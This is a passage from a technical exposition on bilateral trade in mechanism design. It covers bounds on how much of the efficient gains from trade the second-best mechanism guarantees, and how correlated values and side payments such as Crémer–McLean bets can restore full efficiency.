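The first part is at most the profit the seller could make with the seller's best offer, and the second is at most the profit the buyer could make with the buyer's best offer. Since Λ(x) is not negative for a feasible rule, the second best is at most the sum of these two profits. The trader who receives an offer never loses, so each offer produces gains at least as large as the offerer's profit. The gains from the two offers therefore add up to at least the second best, and tossing a coin to decide who makes the offer yields at least half of it. With uniform priors the coin toss yields 1/8, which is well over half of the second best, 9/64.

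This argument does not show how far the second best itself falls below the first best. In 2022, *Approximately Efficient Bilateral Trade* gave the first guarantee that holds for all independent priors, showing that a random offer secures at least 1/8.23 of the first best, or 12 percent. Fei raised the guarantee to 1/3.15, or 31.7 percent, in the same year. The share of the first best that the second best guarantees therefore lay between 31.7 and 73.6 percent.

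Better analysis of offers could not have closed this gap. Liu and colleagues report that Shang and Chen have since constructed priors for which a random offer secures less than 43.7 percent of the first best.

### At least half, for any independent priors

In June 2026, Liu and colleagues proved that the second best is at least half of the first best for all independent priors on non-negative values with a finite first best. No larger fraction would be correct, because the ratio gets arbitrarily close to one half for some pairs of priors.

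Their proof starts from the duality result of the previous section, by which the second best is the smallest value, over all λ ≥ 0, of the largest attainable gains plus λ·Λ(x). It is therefore enough to find, for every pair of priors and every λ, a monotone rule x with

gains + λ·Λ(x) ≥ ½·(first best).

The rule may change with λ and may run a deficit, so a designer may not be able to use it. Because the rule has this freedom, the proof never has to identify the λ that balances the budget and so doesn't need a formula.

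Liu and colleagues then switch to the regular seller prior built from the ironed virtual values. This leaves the maximum of the Lagrangian unchanged and does not lower the first best, so a proof for the new prior also holds for the old one.

For a fixed λ and seller's prior, we can treat the problem as a game in which an opponent chooses the buyer's prior to make the inequality fail, and the designer then chooses a rule to make it hold. The margin, meaning the left-hand side minus the right-hand side, is linear in the trade probabilities and, separately, in the probabilities of the buyer's values. By a minimax theorem, the designer does just as well by choosing first, so the proof can look for a single rule that works against every buyer prior.

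This makes the problem much easier to handle. Let the values be whole numbers. The margin is then a weighted sum of terms H(b), one for each buyer value, and the weights are the buyer's probabilities:

H(b) = Σ f_S(s)·[(b − s)·((1 + λ)·x(s,b) − ½) − λ·Σ x(s′,b) − λ·Σ x(s,b′)].

The outer sum runs over seller values s below b, and the inner sums run over the values s′ and b′ strictly between s and b. The first inner sum is the rent of a seller who could imitate sellers with higher values. The second is the rent of a buyer who could imitate buyers with lower values. H(b) does not depend on the buyer's prior, and the opponent could choose a prior that makes any one buyer value certain, so the rule works against every prior exactly when H(b) ≥ 0 for every b.

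### Filling in the rule one buyer value at a time

H(b) depends only on the trades of buyers with values up to b, so Liu and colleagues construct the rule in increasing order of b. For each new buyer value, they copy the trade probabilities from the value below. If H(b) is negative, they start with the lowest-value seller who does not yet trade for certain and raise that seller's trade probability, moving to the next seller whenever one reaches probability 1, until H(b) is zero.

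Their example has λ = 1 and sellers with values 0, 1, 2 and 3, whose probabilities are 1/10, 1/5, 3/10 and 2/5. For b = 1, only the seller with value 0 can trade, and H(1) = (2·x(0,1) − ½)/10, which is zero at x(0,1) = 1/4. The first four steps are:

| Buyer value b | H(b) after copying | Correction | Trade probabilities of sellers 0, 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1/20 | raise seller 0 to 1/4 | 1/4, 0, 0, 0 |
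| 2 | −1/8 | raise seller 0 to 9/16 | 9/16, 0, 0, 0 |
| 3 | −39/160 | raise seller 0 to 31/32 | 31/32, 0, 0, 0 |
| 4 | −129/320 | raise seller 0 to 1, then seller 1 to 11/32 | 1, 11/32, 0, 0 |

The copied rule falls further short at each of these steps, partly because every sale to a low-value buyer adds to the rents of all buyers with higher values. Each correction therefore makes the later ones harder. The construction could fail because no sellers with values below b remain, or because it reaches a seller who adds so much rent that further trade no longer raises H(b).

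To rule out both, Liu and colleagues suppose that some seller prior makes the construction fail and take the shortest such example. After any step that ends with H(b) = 0, what happens next depends only on the trade probability of the marginal seller and on the ratios F_S(s − 1)/f_S(s) for that seller and those with higher values. Runs with different histories can therefore be compared, and the run that has already committed to more trade is closer to failure. Liu and colleagues then delete the first positive ratio from the shortest failing example. They show that the shorter run either fails too or reaches a point where it has committed to at least as much trade as the original run, so that the original failure carries over. The shorter example fails in both cases, which contradicts the assumption that the original was the shortest.

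The number one half comes from how often the lowest-value seller must trade. Suppose the target is a fraction β of the first best, and no other seller can help to reach it. In the least favourable case, the lowest-value seller must trade with probability β·G, where G is always below 2 but can be arbitrarily close to it. If β = ½, this probability is always below 1.

### Priors for which half is lost

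To show that one half cannot be improved, Liu and colleagues construct a family of priors on values between 0 and 1. With a number α between 0 and 1 and a small number ε, their priors are

F_S(s) = (ε/(ε + 1 − s))^α, 1 − F_B(b) = (ε/(ε + b))^α.

The buyer's value is exactly 1 with a small probability P, and the seller's is exactly 0 with the same probability. The buyer's value is usually close to 0, and the seller's is usually close to 1.

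The accounting from the four-case sale shows where the loss comes from. A sale between a seller at 0 and a buyer at 1 gains 1 and adds no rent. This pair has probability P², so it contributes P² to the budget. A sale between a seller at 0 and a buyer with a lower value b gains b but adds a rent of (b + ε)/α. For very small ε, it drains about b/λ from the budget, with λ = α/(1 − α) as before, so it gains λ per unit drained. By symmetry, a sale between a buyer at 1 and a seller with a value above 0 has the same return. If neither trader has an extreme value, the sale adds rent on both sides and gains less than 1 per unit drained.

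The designer therefore spends the whole surplus of P² on sales in which one trader has an extreme value. On a diagram with s and b as axes, these sales lie along the two edges s = 0 and b = 1. The best rule lets a seller at 0 trade with every buyer above some cutoff y, and a buyer at 1 trade with every seller below 1 − y. At a return of λ, the surplus pays for edge sales worth λ·P². Adding the P² from the pair (0, 1) gives

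second best ≈ (1 + λ)·P².

McAfee's formula for the first best gives

first best ≈ P²·I(α), where I(α) = ∫ dt/(t(1 − t))^α, for t from 0 to 1.

When α is close to 1, nearly all of this integral comes from t near 0 and near 1. Each end contributes about 1/(1 − α) = 1 + λ, so the first best is about 2(1 + λ)·P², or twice the second best.

When α = 0.9, λ = 9 and the first best is 19.7 in units of P². The pair (0, 1) contributes 1, each edge contributes 9, and the interior, where neither trader has an extreme value, contributes 0.7. The second best is 10, or 50.7 percent of the first best, and consists of the pair (0, 1) and half of each edge. It gives up every interior sale, but almost all of the loss comes from the lower half of each edge, where a seller at 0 meets one of the very many buyers with values below y, here about 0.001, or a buyer at 1 meets a seller whose value is equally close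 to 1.

These priors are very unusual. At α = 0.9, ε has to be about 10^(−17) before the ratio comes within one percentage point of 50.7%. The ratio approaches one half if ε goes to 0 first and α then goes to 1, but Liu and colleagues show that it approaches 1 if α goes to 1 first. At α = 1, the cutoff y is slightly below ε, and the sales below it account for a vanishing share of the gains. The theorem therefore gives a lower bound that the ratio comes near only under such unusual priors, and it does not imply that private information typically destroys half the gains from trade.

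### An explicit mechanism, and what a subsidy adds

The greedy rule generally differs for each λ and may run a deficit. In *Second-Best Gains from Trade in Matching Markets*, Bei, Li and colleagues (2026) prove the same bound with a rule a designer could use.

The rule uses a buyer's rank, which is the probability that a randomly drawn buyer's value is at least as high as theirs, and a seller's rank, which is the probability that a randomly drawn seller's value is at least as low as theirs. The most eager traders therefore have ranks near 0. The designer draws a random number Z between 0 and 1 with density proportional to 1/(Z(1 − Z))^α, then divides the buyer's rank by Z^α and the seller's by (1 − Z)^α. This treats both traders as less eager than they are, and a draw that barely changes one trader's rank changes the other's a lot. The two trade if a buyer and a seller with the new ranks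 would gain from trading. If either new rank is above 1, they don't trade.

For every α, the gains plus λ·Λ under this rule are at least the first best times

g = 1/((1 − α)·I(α)).

Multiplying the integrand of I(α) by t + (1 − t), which equals 1, splits the integral into two parts, each smaller than 1/(1 − α). So I(α) is less than 2/(1 − α), which implies that g exceeds one half. In the family of priors above, the ratio of second best to first best tends to g as ε shrinks.

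If the efficient rule needs a subsidy, the designer picks the α at which the new rule balances the budget. Such an α exists by the same reasoning as for the rule x^α, but here the priors need not be regular. With Λ = 0, the gains are at least g times the first best, and hence more than half of it. With uniform priors, the budget balances at α = 1/3, and the rule achieves 73 percent of the first best. The second best achieves 84.4 percent and a fixed price of 1/2 achieves 75 percent, but that fixed price doesn't guarantee more than half of the first best for other priors.

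The expression for g also gives a bound for random offers. At λ = 1, α is 1/2, I(α) is π and g is 2/π. The two offers together gain at least as much as the largest Lagrangian at λ = 1, so a random offer secures at least half of g, which is 1/π, or 31.8 percent, of the first best. Jo had derived the same bound earlier in 2026, and Bei, Wu and Zhou later raised it to 1/e, or 36.8 percent.

Bei and colleagues also calculate what an outside subsidy would add. A subsidy of δ times the first best adds λδ times the first best to the Lagrangian, so the guarantee becomes the smallest value of g + λδ over all λ. Without a subsidy, the worst case lies at very large λ, where an extra dollar of budget buys a lot of gains. Even a small subsidy therefore helps considerably:

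| Subsidy, as a share of the first best | Guaranteed share of the first best |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1% | 56.6% |
| 10% | 73.5% |
| 25% | 85.5% |
| 50% | 94.9% |
| 100% | 100% |

A subsidy equal to the first-best gains from trade is always enough for full efficiency, and some priors require that much, as the uniform case showed.

All these guarantees are for mechanisms that allow side payments and require individual rationality only at the interim stage. Bei and colleagues leave open whether the worst-case ratio changes if no trader may lose in any outcome, or if buyers can only pay and sellers can only receive.

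### Better guarantees for narrower classes of priors

The hazard rate of the buyer's prior at b is f_B(b)/(1 − F_B(b)), the reciprocal of the buyer's rent term. Many familiar distributions, including the uniform and the exponential, have hazard rates that never fall. Liu, Qin and Wang prove that if the buyer's prior has this property, the second best is at least 72.49 percent of the first best, whatever the seller's prior. Earlier work had placed the exact figure between 1/(e − 1), or 58.2 percent, and 2/e, or 73.6 percent. The constant has no closed form, and computing it requires solving one equation numerically for each λ and then minimising over λ.

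In the worst cases they find, the buyer's value is exponential apart from an upper limit, as in the calculation that gave 2/e, and only the seller's prior differs. So when the buyer's prior is exponential, choosing the least favourable seller prior lowers the ratio by only about one percentage point, from 73.6% to 72.5%.

Liu, Qin and Wang also find exact guarantees when each trader has few possible values. If the buyer has two and the seller has at most m, the guaranteed fraction is the smallest value of

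1/(1 + α − α² − α^m)

over all α from 0 up to 1. This gives 8/9 for m = 2 (at α = 1/4) and 27/32 for m = 3, and it falls towards 4/5 as m grows. The same figures hold if it is the seller who has two possible values.

In a version of Myerson's sale where eager types are rare, the second best is close to 8/9 of the first best. Suppose the seller is eager with probability 1 percent, valuing the item at $0, and otherwise reluctant, valuing it at $99.75. The buyer is eager with probability 1 percent, valuing it at $100, and otherwise reluctant, valuing it at $0.25. A sale between two eager types produces $100 and adds no rent. A sale between an eager and a reluctant type produces only $0.25, but each of the two kinds is 99 times as common, and together they make up a third of the first best. Each kind also creates a rent of $99.75 for the eager type on the same side of the market as the reluctant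 trader. The surplus from eager pairs is enough to cover the shortfall from only two thirds of the sales with a reluctant trader, so the second best is 89.0 percent of the first best. Making the eager types rarer still, and shrinking the $0.25 in proportion, lowers the ratio toward 8/9. In the original sale, where all cases were equally likely, it was 95 percent.

### Markets with more traders

The best mechanism also guarantees half of the first best in matching markets, where many buyers and sellers can each make one trade. Bei and colleagues prove this for any restrictions on which trades can happen together, as long as removing a trade from a permitted set always leaves a permitted set. Each trader's value is still the same for every partner.

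The argument applies the rank rule to one pair at a time, holding everyone else's reports fixed. If a buyer and a seller trade with each other in the efficient matching, they would still do so if either were more eager. The pair's efficient trades therefore fill a region in the space of ranks that extends towards the most eager traders, just as in bilateral trade. The rank rule shrinks this region, so it can cancel efficient trades but never adds new ones, and the trades that remain are always permitted. Adding up the bounds for all pairs gives half of the first best for the whole market.

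Liu, Qin and Wang show more generally that any fraction guaranteed for all independent priors in bilateral trade is also guaranteed in these markets. Their figures for rising hazard rates and for two-valued buyers also hold there. Competition between possible partners therefore does not make the worst case worse than it is for a single pair.

In a multidimensional market, a trader can have a different value for each possible trade. Such markets lack even the structural description from 1983, because no test as simple as the budget inequality identifies the feasible rules when each type is a list of values. Bergemann and colleagues name "the lack of a useful structural characterization of the second-best mechanism" as a central obstacle. They still prove that the second best is at least half of the first best if values and costs add up across trades.

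Bergemann and colleagues work with the linear program in which the payments are unknowns. Its dual assigns a multiplier to each honesty and participation constraint and a multiplier λ to the budget constraint. Every admissible set of multipliers gives an upper limit D on the second best, and the smallest of these limits equals the second best. Researchers usually choose one convenient set, but Bergemann and colleagues prove that D is at least half of the first best for *every* admissible set, so they don't need to know which set is optimal.

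For one buyer and one seller, the prices turn true values into virtual values, and the proof reverses this with a random process. The process starts at a trader's true type and moves between types, at rates that depend on the prices, for a random time with mean 1. The expected virtual value where the process stops is the trader's true value. The first best is therefore at most the expected gains calculated from virtual values at the buyer's and seller's stopping points, counting negative gains as zero.

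The stopping points are distributed differently from the original types, but a type's probability grows by a factor of at most e^(αt) by time t. If the two traders' stopping times are independent, the product of their factors averages (1 + λ)², which is too large. Bergemann and colleagues therefore pair a long time for one trader with a short time for the other by setting the times to −ln u and −ln(1 − u) for the same random u between 0 and 1. The product then averages I(α), the integral from the tight family. Since I(α) is less than 2(1 + λ), the first best is at most 2D.

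### Which steps need independence

All these proofs assume that different traders' values are independent. Bergemann and colleagues allow correlation among one trader's own values, but this does not invalidate their proof because it gives that trader no information about other traders' values.

The budget constraint can be given a Lagrange multiplier even when values are correlated, because the linear program for a joint distribution still has a dual. But the proof of the one-half theorem also requires the surplus Λ(x) to depend only on the allocation rule, and correlation rules this out.

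Liu and colleagues use independence again when they let an opponent vary the buyer's prior. H(b) does not depend on that prior because the probabilities f_S(s) in it are the same for every buyer value. If the values were correlated, the distribution of seller values would depend on the buyer's value. Changing the probabilities of the buyer's values would also change what each seller believes about the buyer, and therefore which rules make truthful reporting optimal for the seller. The margin would no longer split into one fixed inequality per buyer value, so the greedy construction could not begin.

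In the proof by Bei and colleagues, independence means that the two ranks are independent and uniform, so the first best is an integral of b − s over a region of the unit square. The designer can then shrink the region in one direction without changing the distribution of ranks in the other. Bergemann and colleagues need independence to multiply the two growth factors. They bound the buyer's and the seller's distributions separately, and the product bounds the joint distribution only if the two types are independent.

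## The step that fails when the two values are correlated

The 1983 derivation of the information rents assumes that sellers with different values have the same beliefs about the buyer. When the two values are correlated, these beliefs differ, so Myerson and Satterthwaite's argument fails at its first line. For instance, a seller who values the item highly may expect the buyer to value it highly too.

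### Rents when beliefs change with the value

Let F(s|b) be the probability that a buyer with value b assigns to the seller's value being at most s, and let f(s|b) be its density. F(b|s) and f(b|s) are the seller's beliefs about the buyer. Suppose that both densities change smoothly with the trader's own value. If p(s,b) is the payment from buyer to seller, with or without a sale, a buyer with value b who reports r expects

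∫ (b·x(s,r) − p(s,r))·f(s|b) ds.

Now let a buyer with a higher value b′ imitate the buyer with value b. The item is worth more to the imitator, who also weighs the possible sellers differently. Honesty therefore requires

U_B(b′) ≥ U_B(b) + (b′ − b)·∫ x(s,b)·f(s|b′) ds + ∫ (b·x(s,b) − p(s,b))·(f(s|b′) − f(s|b)) ds.

The last integral is zero under independence. Combining this inequality with its mirror image and letting b′ approach b gives, wherever U_B has a slope,

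U_B′(b) = ∫ x(s,b)·f(s|b) ds + ∫ (b·x(s,b) − p(s,b))·∂f(s|b)/∂b ds.

The seller's slope gains a similar term:

U_S′(s) = −∫ x(s,b)·f(b|s) db + ∫ (p(s,b) − s·x(s,b))·∂f(b|s)/∂s db.

A trader's rent is still the sum of these slopes, but the slopes now depend on the payments. Two mechanisms with the same allocation rule can therefore give traders different rents, even if the highest-value seller and the lowest-value buyer get the same rent in both.

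A lump sum does not change the slope of the buyer's rent, because f(s|b) integrates to 1 for every b and its changes cancel out. The new term depends on how the buyer's payoff varies with the seller's report. Suppose higher-value buyers expect higher-value sellers, and the mechanism gives buyers less when the seller's value is high. The new term is then negative, and the buyer's rent grows more slowly than the probability of trade alone would imply.

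A designer can use this to remove the rent altogether. Satterthwaite, Williams and Zachariadis (2013), in *Optimality versus Practicality in Market Design*, set out a mechanism of this kind from *Correlated Information and Mechanism Design* (McAfee and Reny, 1992). Trade is efficient, and the buyer's payment depends on whether a sale happens. Take a buyer who has an even chance of a sale, and suppose that for a fixed report this chance falls by 25 percentage points per dollar of true value. If the buyer's payoff is D dollars higher with a sale than without one, the slope of their expected payoff is

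0.5 − 0.25·D,

which is zero at D = 2. The designer can let this buyer gain $1 if there is a sale and charge them $1 if there is none, so that they expect nothing on average. The VCG mechanism produces the same sales but leaves the same buyer an expected profit.

If the chance of a sale fell by only a quarter of a percentage point per dollar, the gain and the charge would each have to be $100. Satterthwaite and colleagues note that these payments grow without bound as the values approach independence.

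### Three pairs of values

An example with three possible pairs shows how much can depend on a small payment. The seller's value is $0 or $5.10 and the buyer's is $1 or $7.10:

| Seller's value | Buyer's value | Probability | Gain from a sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1 | 1/2 | $1 |
| $0 | $7.10 | 1/4 | $7.10 |
| $5.10 | $7.10 | 1/4 | $2 |

The fourth pair, a $5.10 seller and a $1 buyer, never occurs, so trade is always worthwhile. A $0 seller thinks the buyer's value is $1 with probability 2/3 and $7.10 with probability 1/3, while a $5.10 seller knows it is $7.10. A $1 buyer knows the seller's value is $0, and a $7.10 buyer thinks the two seller values are equally likely.

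Suppose first that money changes hands only when there is a sale, at a price between the two values. The $1 buyer then pays at most $1, and the $5.10 seller must receive at least $5.10. To check whether every pair can trade, let p be the price between a $0 seller and a $7.10 buyer.

If the $0 seller claims $5.10, they sell only to the $7.10 buyer, and for at least $5.10. A $1 buyer would not pay that much, so the reports ($5.10, $1) lead to no sale and no payment. The lie brings at least 5.10/3 on average, and honesty brings at most (2·1 + p)/3. The seller is therefore honest only if

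p ≥ 5.10 − 2 = $3.10.

If the $7.10 buyer claims $1, they buy only from the $0 seller and gain at least $6.10 half the time. Honesty brings them 7.10 − p half the time and at most $2 otherwise, so they are honest only if

p ≤ 7.10 + 2 − 6.10 = $3.00.

No price satisfies both conditions. Dobzinski and Shaulker use the same two bounds to rule out full trade in a larger family of joint distributions that includes this one.

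### A payment that never takes place

Now add one rule. If the reports are ($5.10, $1), there is still no sale, but the seller pays the buyer 10 cents. Honest traders never produce these reports. Let the three pairs trade at $1, $2.90 and $5.10 respectively. Each trader has only one possible lie:

| Trader | Lie | Expected payoff from honesty | Expected payoff from lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 seller | claim $5.10 | (2·1 + 2.90)/3 = $1.63 | (5.10 − 2·0.10)/3 = $1.63 |
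| $5.10 seller | claim $0 | $0 | 2.90 − 5.10 = −$2.20 |
| $1 buyer | claim $7.10 | $0 | 1 − 2.90 = −$1.90 |
| $7.10 buyer | claim $1 | (4.20 + 2)/2 = $3.10 | (6.10 + 0.10)/2 = $3.10 |

Neither trader gains by lying or expects to lose by taking part. The seller always receives exactly what the buyer pays, so the budget balances, and the sale goes ahead whenever the buyer values the good more than the seller does.

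The payment works because the two types who might lie, the $0 seller and the $7.10 buyer, assign it different probabilities. A $0 seller who claims $5.10 is twice as likely to meet a $1 buyer, and pay the 10 cents, as to make a sale. The payment therefore lowers the minimum price that keeps this seller honest by 20 cents, from $3.10 to $2.90. It also gives the $7.10 buyer a new reason to claim $1, but this buyer thinks the two sellers are equally likely, so the maximum price that keeps the buyer honest falls by only 10 cents, from $3.00 to $2.90. With any smaller payment, the seller's minimum would still be above the buyer's maximum. If a mediator kept the money instead of passing it to the buyer, a payment of 5 cents would be enough, with p at $3.00.

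No trader loses in any outcome that honest reports can produce, so the mechanism is ex post individually rational in that sense. It would fail a stricter requirement that also covered impossible pairs of values, because a seller with value $5.10 facing a buyer with value $1 would lose 10 cents. Dobzinski and Shaulker define sales and prices only for pairs that can occur, so their mechanisms cannot include such a payment.

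### The same payment under independence

If the values are independent but have the same two priors, the buyer's value is $1 or $7.10 with equal probability, and the seller's is $0 with probability 3/4. A $5.10 seller meets a $1 buyer half the time and has to pay the 10 cents, which costs 5 cents on average. If that seller was only just willing to take part before, the price they receive from a $7.10 buyer must rise by 10 cents to keep them willing. A $0 seller who claims a value of $5.10 loses the same 5 cents on average and gets the same higher price, so the lie is as attractive as before.

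A buyer who reports $1 receives the 10 cents a quarter of the time, whatever their true value. The $1 buyer can therefore pay slightly more for the item, and the higher price exactly cancels what the 10-cent payment added to the $7.10 buyer's gain from lying.

The general reason is that under independence the expected value of a payment depends only on the trader's report, not on the true value behind it. A lemma in *Information Design with Elicitation and Strategic Coordination* (2023) shows that a designer can then replace a payment that depends on everyone's reports with its average given the trader's own report, without disturbing the equilibrium. Side payments can therefore shift money between types only in ways that a payment based on the trader's own report could match. d'Aspremont and Crémer describe independence as one extreme in the theory and the case where a trader's beliefs determine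 their preferences as the other. The three-pair example is at the second extreme, because a seller who is certain to meet a $7.10 buyer must value the item at $5.10.

A formula for two values on each side covers both cases. Let w₁, w₂ and w₃ be the probabilities of the three pairs in the order of the first table, and w₄ the probability of the pair that should not trade. Each dollar that the seller pays the buyer when the reports are those of the fourth pair changes the room between the two bounds on p by

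(w₁ − w₃)·(w₁w₃ − w₂w₄)/(w₁w₂w₃)

dollars, after adjusting the other two prices so that the $1 buyer and the $5.10 seller still just break even. In the example this is 1, so 10 cents closes a gap of 10 cents. Under independence w₁w₃ equals w₂w₄, and the effect is zero for a payment of any size.

The example still works if the fourth pair is possible. If that pair has a probability of 5 percent and neither prior changes, the other three pairs have probabilities of 45, 30 and 20 percent. The payment must then be about $1.82, and a $5.10 seller makes it one time in five, when they meet a $1 buyer. The price of about $5.56 that they receive from a $7.10 buyer compensates them for this loss. Full trade remains possible under interim individual rationality but no longer under ex post individual rationality.

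If the probability of the fourth pair rises above about 8 percent (the values become independent at 12.5 percent), even this fails. The payment has to be so large, and p so low, that the $1 buyer would rather claim $7.10. So correlation alone does not guarantee that an exactly balanced side payment can make full trade possible. This is consistent with *Individually Rational, Balanced-Budget Bayesian Mechanisms and the Informed Principal Problem* (Kosenok and Severinov, 2002), which gives conditions under which exactly balanced payments exist for every rule with non-negative expected gains. Those conditions fail for two traders with the same number of possible values.

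### What lapses from the two theorems

Theorem 1 of Myerson and Satterthwaite contains four claims about honest mechanisms, and none of them carries over to correlated values:

- The payoffs of the highest-value seller and the lowest-value buyer add up to Λ(x). This needs rents that depend only on the allocation rule, and the new terms in the slopes contain payments.
- The seller's average chance of trade never rises with their value, and the buyer's never falls with theirs. A fixed price of $1 in the three-pair example already breaks this. Honesty is a dominant strategy, yet the $1 buyer always trades and the $7.10 buyer only half the time, because the latter often meets a seller who refuses.
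- Every feasible rule has Λ(x) ≥ 0. For the two priors in the example, treated as independent, the efficient rule has a Λ of about −$0.91. With the actual joint distribution, the 10-cent payment makes the rule feasible.
- Monotone averages and Λ(x) ≥ 0 are enough for suitable payments to exist. The version of Myerson's four-case sale in which the eager types meet more often is a counterexample, since 5/6 passes both tests there but only 3/4 is feasible. A side payment cannot raise this limit, because w₁ equals w₃ and the formula above gives zero.

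The second claim can fail much more drastically. Suppose the designer of the three-pair market wants to sell only to the $1 buyer, at $1, and never to the $7.10 buyer. Normally, the $7.10 buyer would claim $1 and gain $6.10 half the time. Fining the buyer $6.10 when the reports are ($5.10, $1) removes this incentive, and an honest buyer never pays the fine. The mediator has to keep the fine, because if it went to the seller, a $0 seller would claim $5.10. No other exactly balanced payments can implement this rule, so weak and exact budget balance also stop being equivalent.

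When Theorem 1 fails, so do the corollary that efficient trade is impossible when the ranges of the two values overlap and the formula for the smallest subsidy. McAfee and Reny describe correlated distributions under which two traders can bargain efficiently, and call the inefficiency due to private information an artefact of assuming independence.

Both parts of Theorem 2, the optimality of x^α and the existence of a suitable α, use Λ as the budget and the monotonicity conditions as the test of honesty, so neither part carries over to correlated values. The method can still be applied, but its answer can be wrong. In the three-pair example, a designer who treated the two priors as independent would approve every sale between a $0 seller and a $1 buyer but only 45 percent of those between a $5.10 seller and a $7.10 buyer. Under the true probabilities, that rule achieves about 90 percent of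 the gains from trade, while a 10-cent side payment would achieve all of them.

The revelation principle still holds, since its proof never uses independence. The linear program also still works, provided that the payments remain among its unknowns. But the designer must now decide which payments to allow before checking whether an allocation rule is feasible. In the three-pair example, if money moves only with a sale and lotteries are not allowed, a fixed price of $1 achieves 82 percent of the first best, and no mechanism does better. With lotteries, a mechanism can achieve 99.6 percent by blocking only one in 41 of the sales between a $0 seller and a $1 buyer. A mechanism with the side payment achieves 100 percent.

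## When side payments make full efficiency possible

In the three-pair example, a 10-cent payment makes full trade possible because the two traders who might lie disagree about how likely the payment is. Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean developed a general method based on this kind of disagreement in a 1985 paper and in *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions* (1988). Each trader's report comes with a bet on what the other trader will report. Honest traders expect to break even on the bet. Liars have different beliefs about the other trader and expect to lose, and if the stakes are high enough, the expected loss outweighs any gain from lying.

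Somebody has to take the other side of these bets. Suppose at first that a mediator does, and has to break even only in expectation.

### A bet on the other trader's rank

In Myerson's four-case sale, the seller's value is either low ($0) or high ($80), and the buyer's is either low ($20) or high ($100). If each trader's two values are still equally likely, but the traders' values are both low or both high with probability (1 + ρ)/2, then ρ is the correlation between them.

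If we also keep Myerson's prices, the two eager types trade at $50, and any other trade takes place at the reluctant trader's own value. A $100 buyer then expects to gain 35 − 15ρ dollars by reporting honestly and 40 − 40ρ by claiming $20, so lying gains the buyer an extra 5 − 25ρ. The $0 seller has the same incentive to claim $80. When ρ is at least 0.2, neither gains by lying, so trade can be efficient without bets.

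For ρ between 0 and 0.2, the mediator attaches a bet to the report of $20. The buyer wins (1 − ρ)m if the seller reports $0 and loses (1 + ρ)m if the seller reports $80. To a buyer whose value really is $20, the bet is worth

(1 + ρ)/2·(1 − ρ)m − (1 − ρ)/2·(1 + ρ)m = 0.

A $100 buyer who claims $20 is less likely to meet a $0 seller, and expects

(1 − ρ)/2·(1 − ρ)m − (1 + ρ)/2·(1 + ρ)m = −2ρm.

The lie stops paying once m reaches (5 − 25ρ)/(2ρ). A seller who claims $80 gets the mirror image of this bet. All worthwhile sales then go ahead, every trader is willing to take part, and the mediator breaks even on average. (If ρ is negative, the mediator swaps wins and losses.)

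| ρ | A reluctant trader wins | or loses | Share of first best with bets | Share if money moves only with a sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | no bet needed | | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | $11.25 | $13.75 | 100% | 96.7% |
| 0.01 | $235 | $240 | 100% | 95.3% |
| 0.001 | $2,485 | $2,490 | 100% | 95.2% |
| 0 | no bet works | | 95.2% | 95.2% |

The stakes grow like 1/ρ, and the best achievable share jumps at ρ = 0. A designer who believes the values are exactly independent has to block sales that a designer who believes ρ = 0.001 could allow, although the two markets are almost the same.

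With more than two values, the buyer's beliefs form a matrix in which each row gives the probabilities of the seller's values for one buyer value. Suitable bets exist for the buyer if the rows are linearly independent. In the two-value case the determinant is ρ, so the rows are independent whenever ρ is not zero. Crémer and McLean show that a weaker condition is also sufficient, namely that no row is a weighted average of the others. If a $50 buyer's beliefs were the average of a $20 buyer's and a $100 buyer's, an honest $50 buyer would expect to lose any bet that both of the others expected to lose. When the buyer has three possible values and the seller only two, at least one row is always a weighted average of the others. When both traders have the same number of possible values, almost every joint distribution satisfies Crémer and McLean's condition.

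### What McAfee and Reny prove for bilateral trade

Crémer and McLean studied an auctioneer facing bidders who each have finitely many possible values. Gresik studied one buyer and one seller in *Efficient bilateral trade with statistically dependent beliefs* (1991), and a year later McAfee and Reny published two results for values that can fall anywhere in an interval.

One approach adds participation fees to the VCG mechanism, in which the mediator contributes b − s, the buyer's value minus the seller's, to every sale. Before reporting a value, each trader picks a fee from a menu, and the size of every fee depends on the other trader's value. G denotes the expected gains from fully efficient trade. If no type's beliefs are a weighted average of other types' beliefs, then for any ε > 0 some finite menu collects all but at most ε of each trader's expected profit. In expectation, the mediator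 then spends G on the sales, collects at least 2(G − ε) in fees and keeps at least G − 2ε.

The other result states when the explicit payments from the previous section work. Suppose that buyers with higher values always think low seller values less likely, so that F(s|b) falls as b rises, and that

b + F(s|b)/(∂F(s|b)/∂b)

never falls as b rises. An efficient mechanism then exists in which the seller receives all the gains from trade.

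For an example, let both values be uniform between 0 and 1, with joint density 1 + κ(2s − 1)(2b − 1) for some κ between 0 and 1. The correlation is κ/3. Both conditions hold for every κ above zero, and under McAfee and Reny's payments a buyer with value b who reports r expects

−2κ·r(1 − r)·(b − r)².

Honest reporting is therefore optimal and gives an expected payoff of exactly zero. The buyer with value 1/2 wins 1/(2κ) if there is a sale and loses the same amount if there is none. At κ = 0.1 this amount is 5, ten times the item's value to the buyer. At κ = 0 no such payments exist, and the best mechanism achieves 84.4 percent of the possible gains from trade.

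Here, the beliefs of a buyer with value 1/2 are the exact average of the beliefs of buyers with values 0 and 1, so no menu of participation fees can collect all the rents. The explicit mechanism can collect them all because the buyer's payment also depends on whether a sale takes place. McAfee points out this difference in a later summary of the result.

Efficient trade takes less than full extraction, though. In this example a single compulsory fee for each trader is enough. Charge the buyer

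1/8 + (3/(2κ) − 1/2)·(s − 1/2)

on top of the VCG price, and charge the seller the same with 1/2 − b in place of s − 1/2. Neither fee depends on the payer's own report, so honesty remains a dominant strategy. As a function of the trader's value, the expected fee is a straight line, and expected profit is a convex curve that touches this line at 1/2 and lies above it elsewhere, so everyone is willing to take part. The two fees bring in 1/4 on average, while the VCG sales cost the mediator only 1/6 − κ/30.

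### Which participation condition holds

Later accounts of McAfee and Reny's result disagree about whether it relaxes individual rationality. Dobzinski and Shaulker say it does, and the mechanism does violate the ex post requirement they impose, since a buyer who fails to trade has to pay. But under the payments that Satterthwaite and colleagues write out, every type of buyer has an expected payoff of exactly zero, and the seller never loses, since any sale brings in the buyer's reported value. The mechanism therefore satisfies interim individual rationality, the condition that Myerson and Satterthwaite imposed in 1983. The budget balances only in expectation, but the 1983 impossibility result also holds under that weaker requirement, so the two results differ only in whether the values are correlated.

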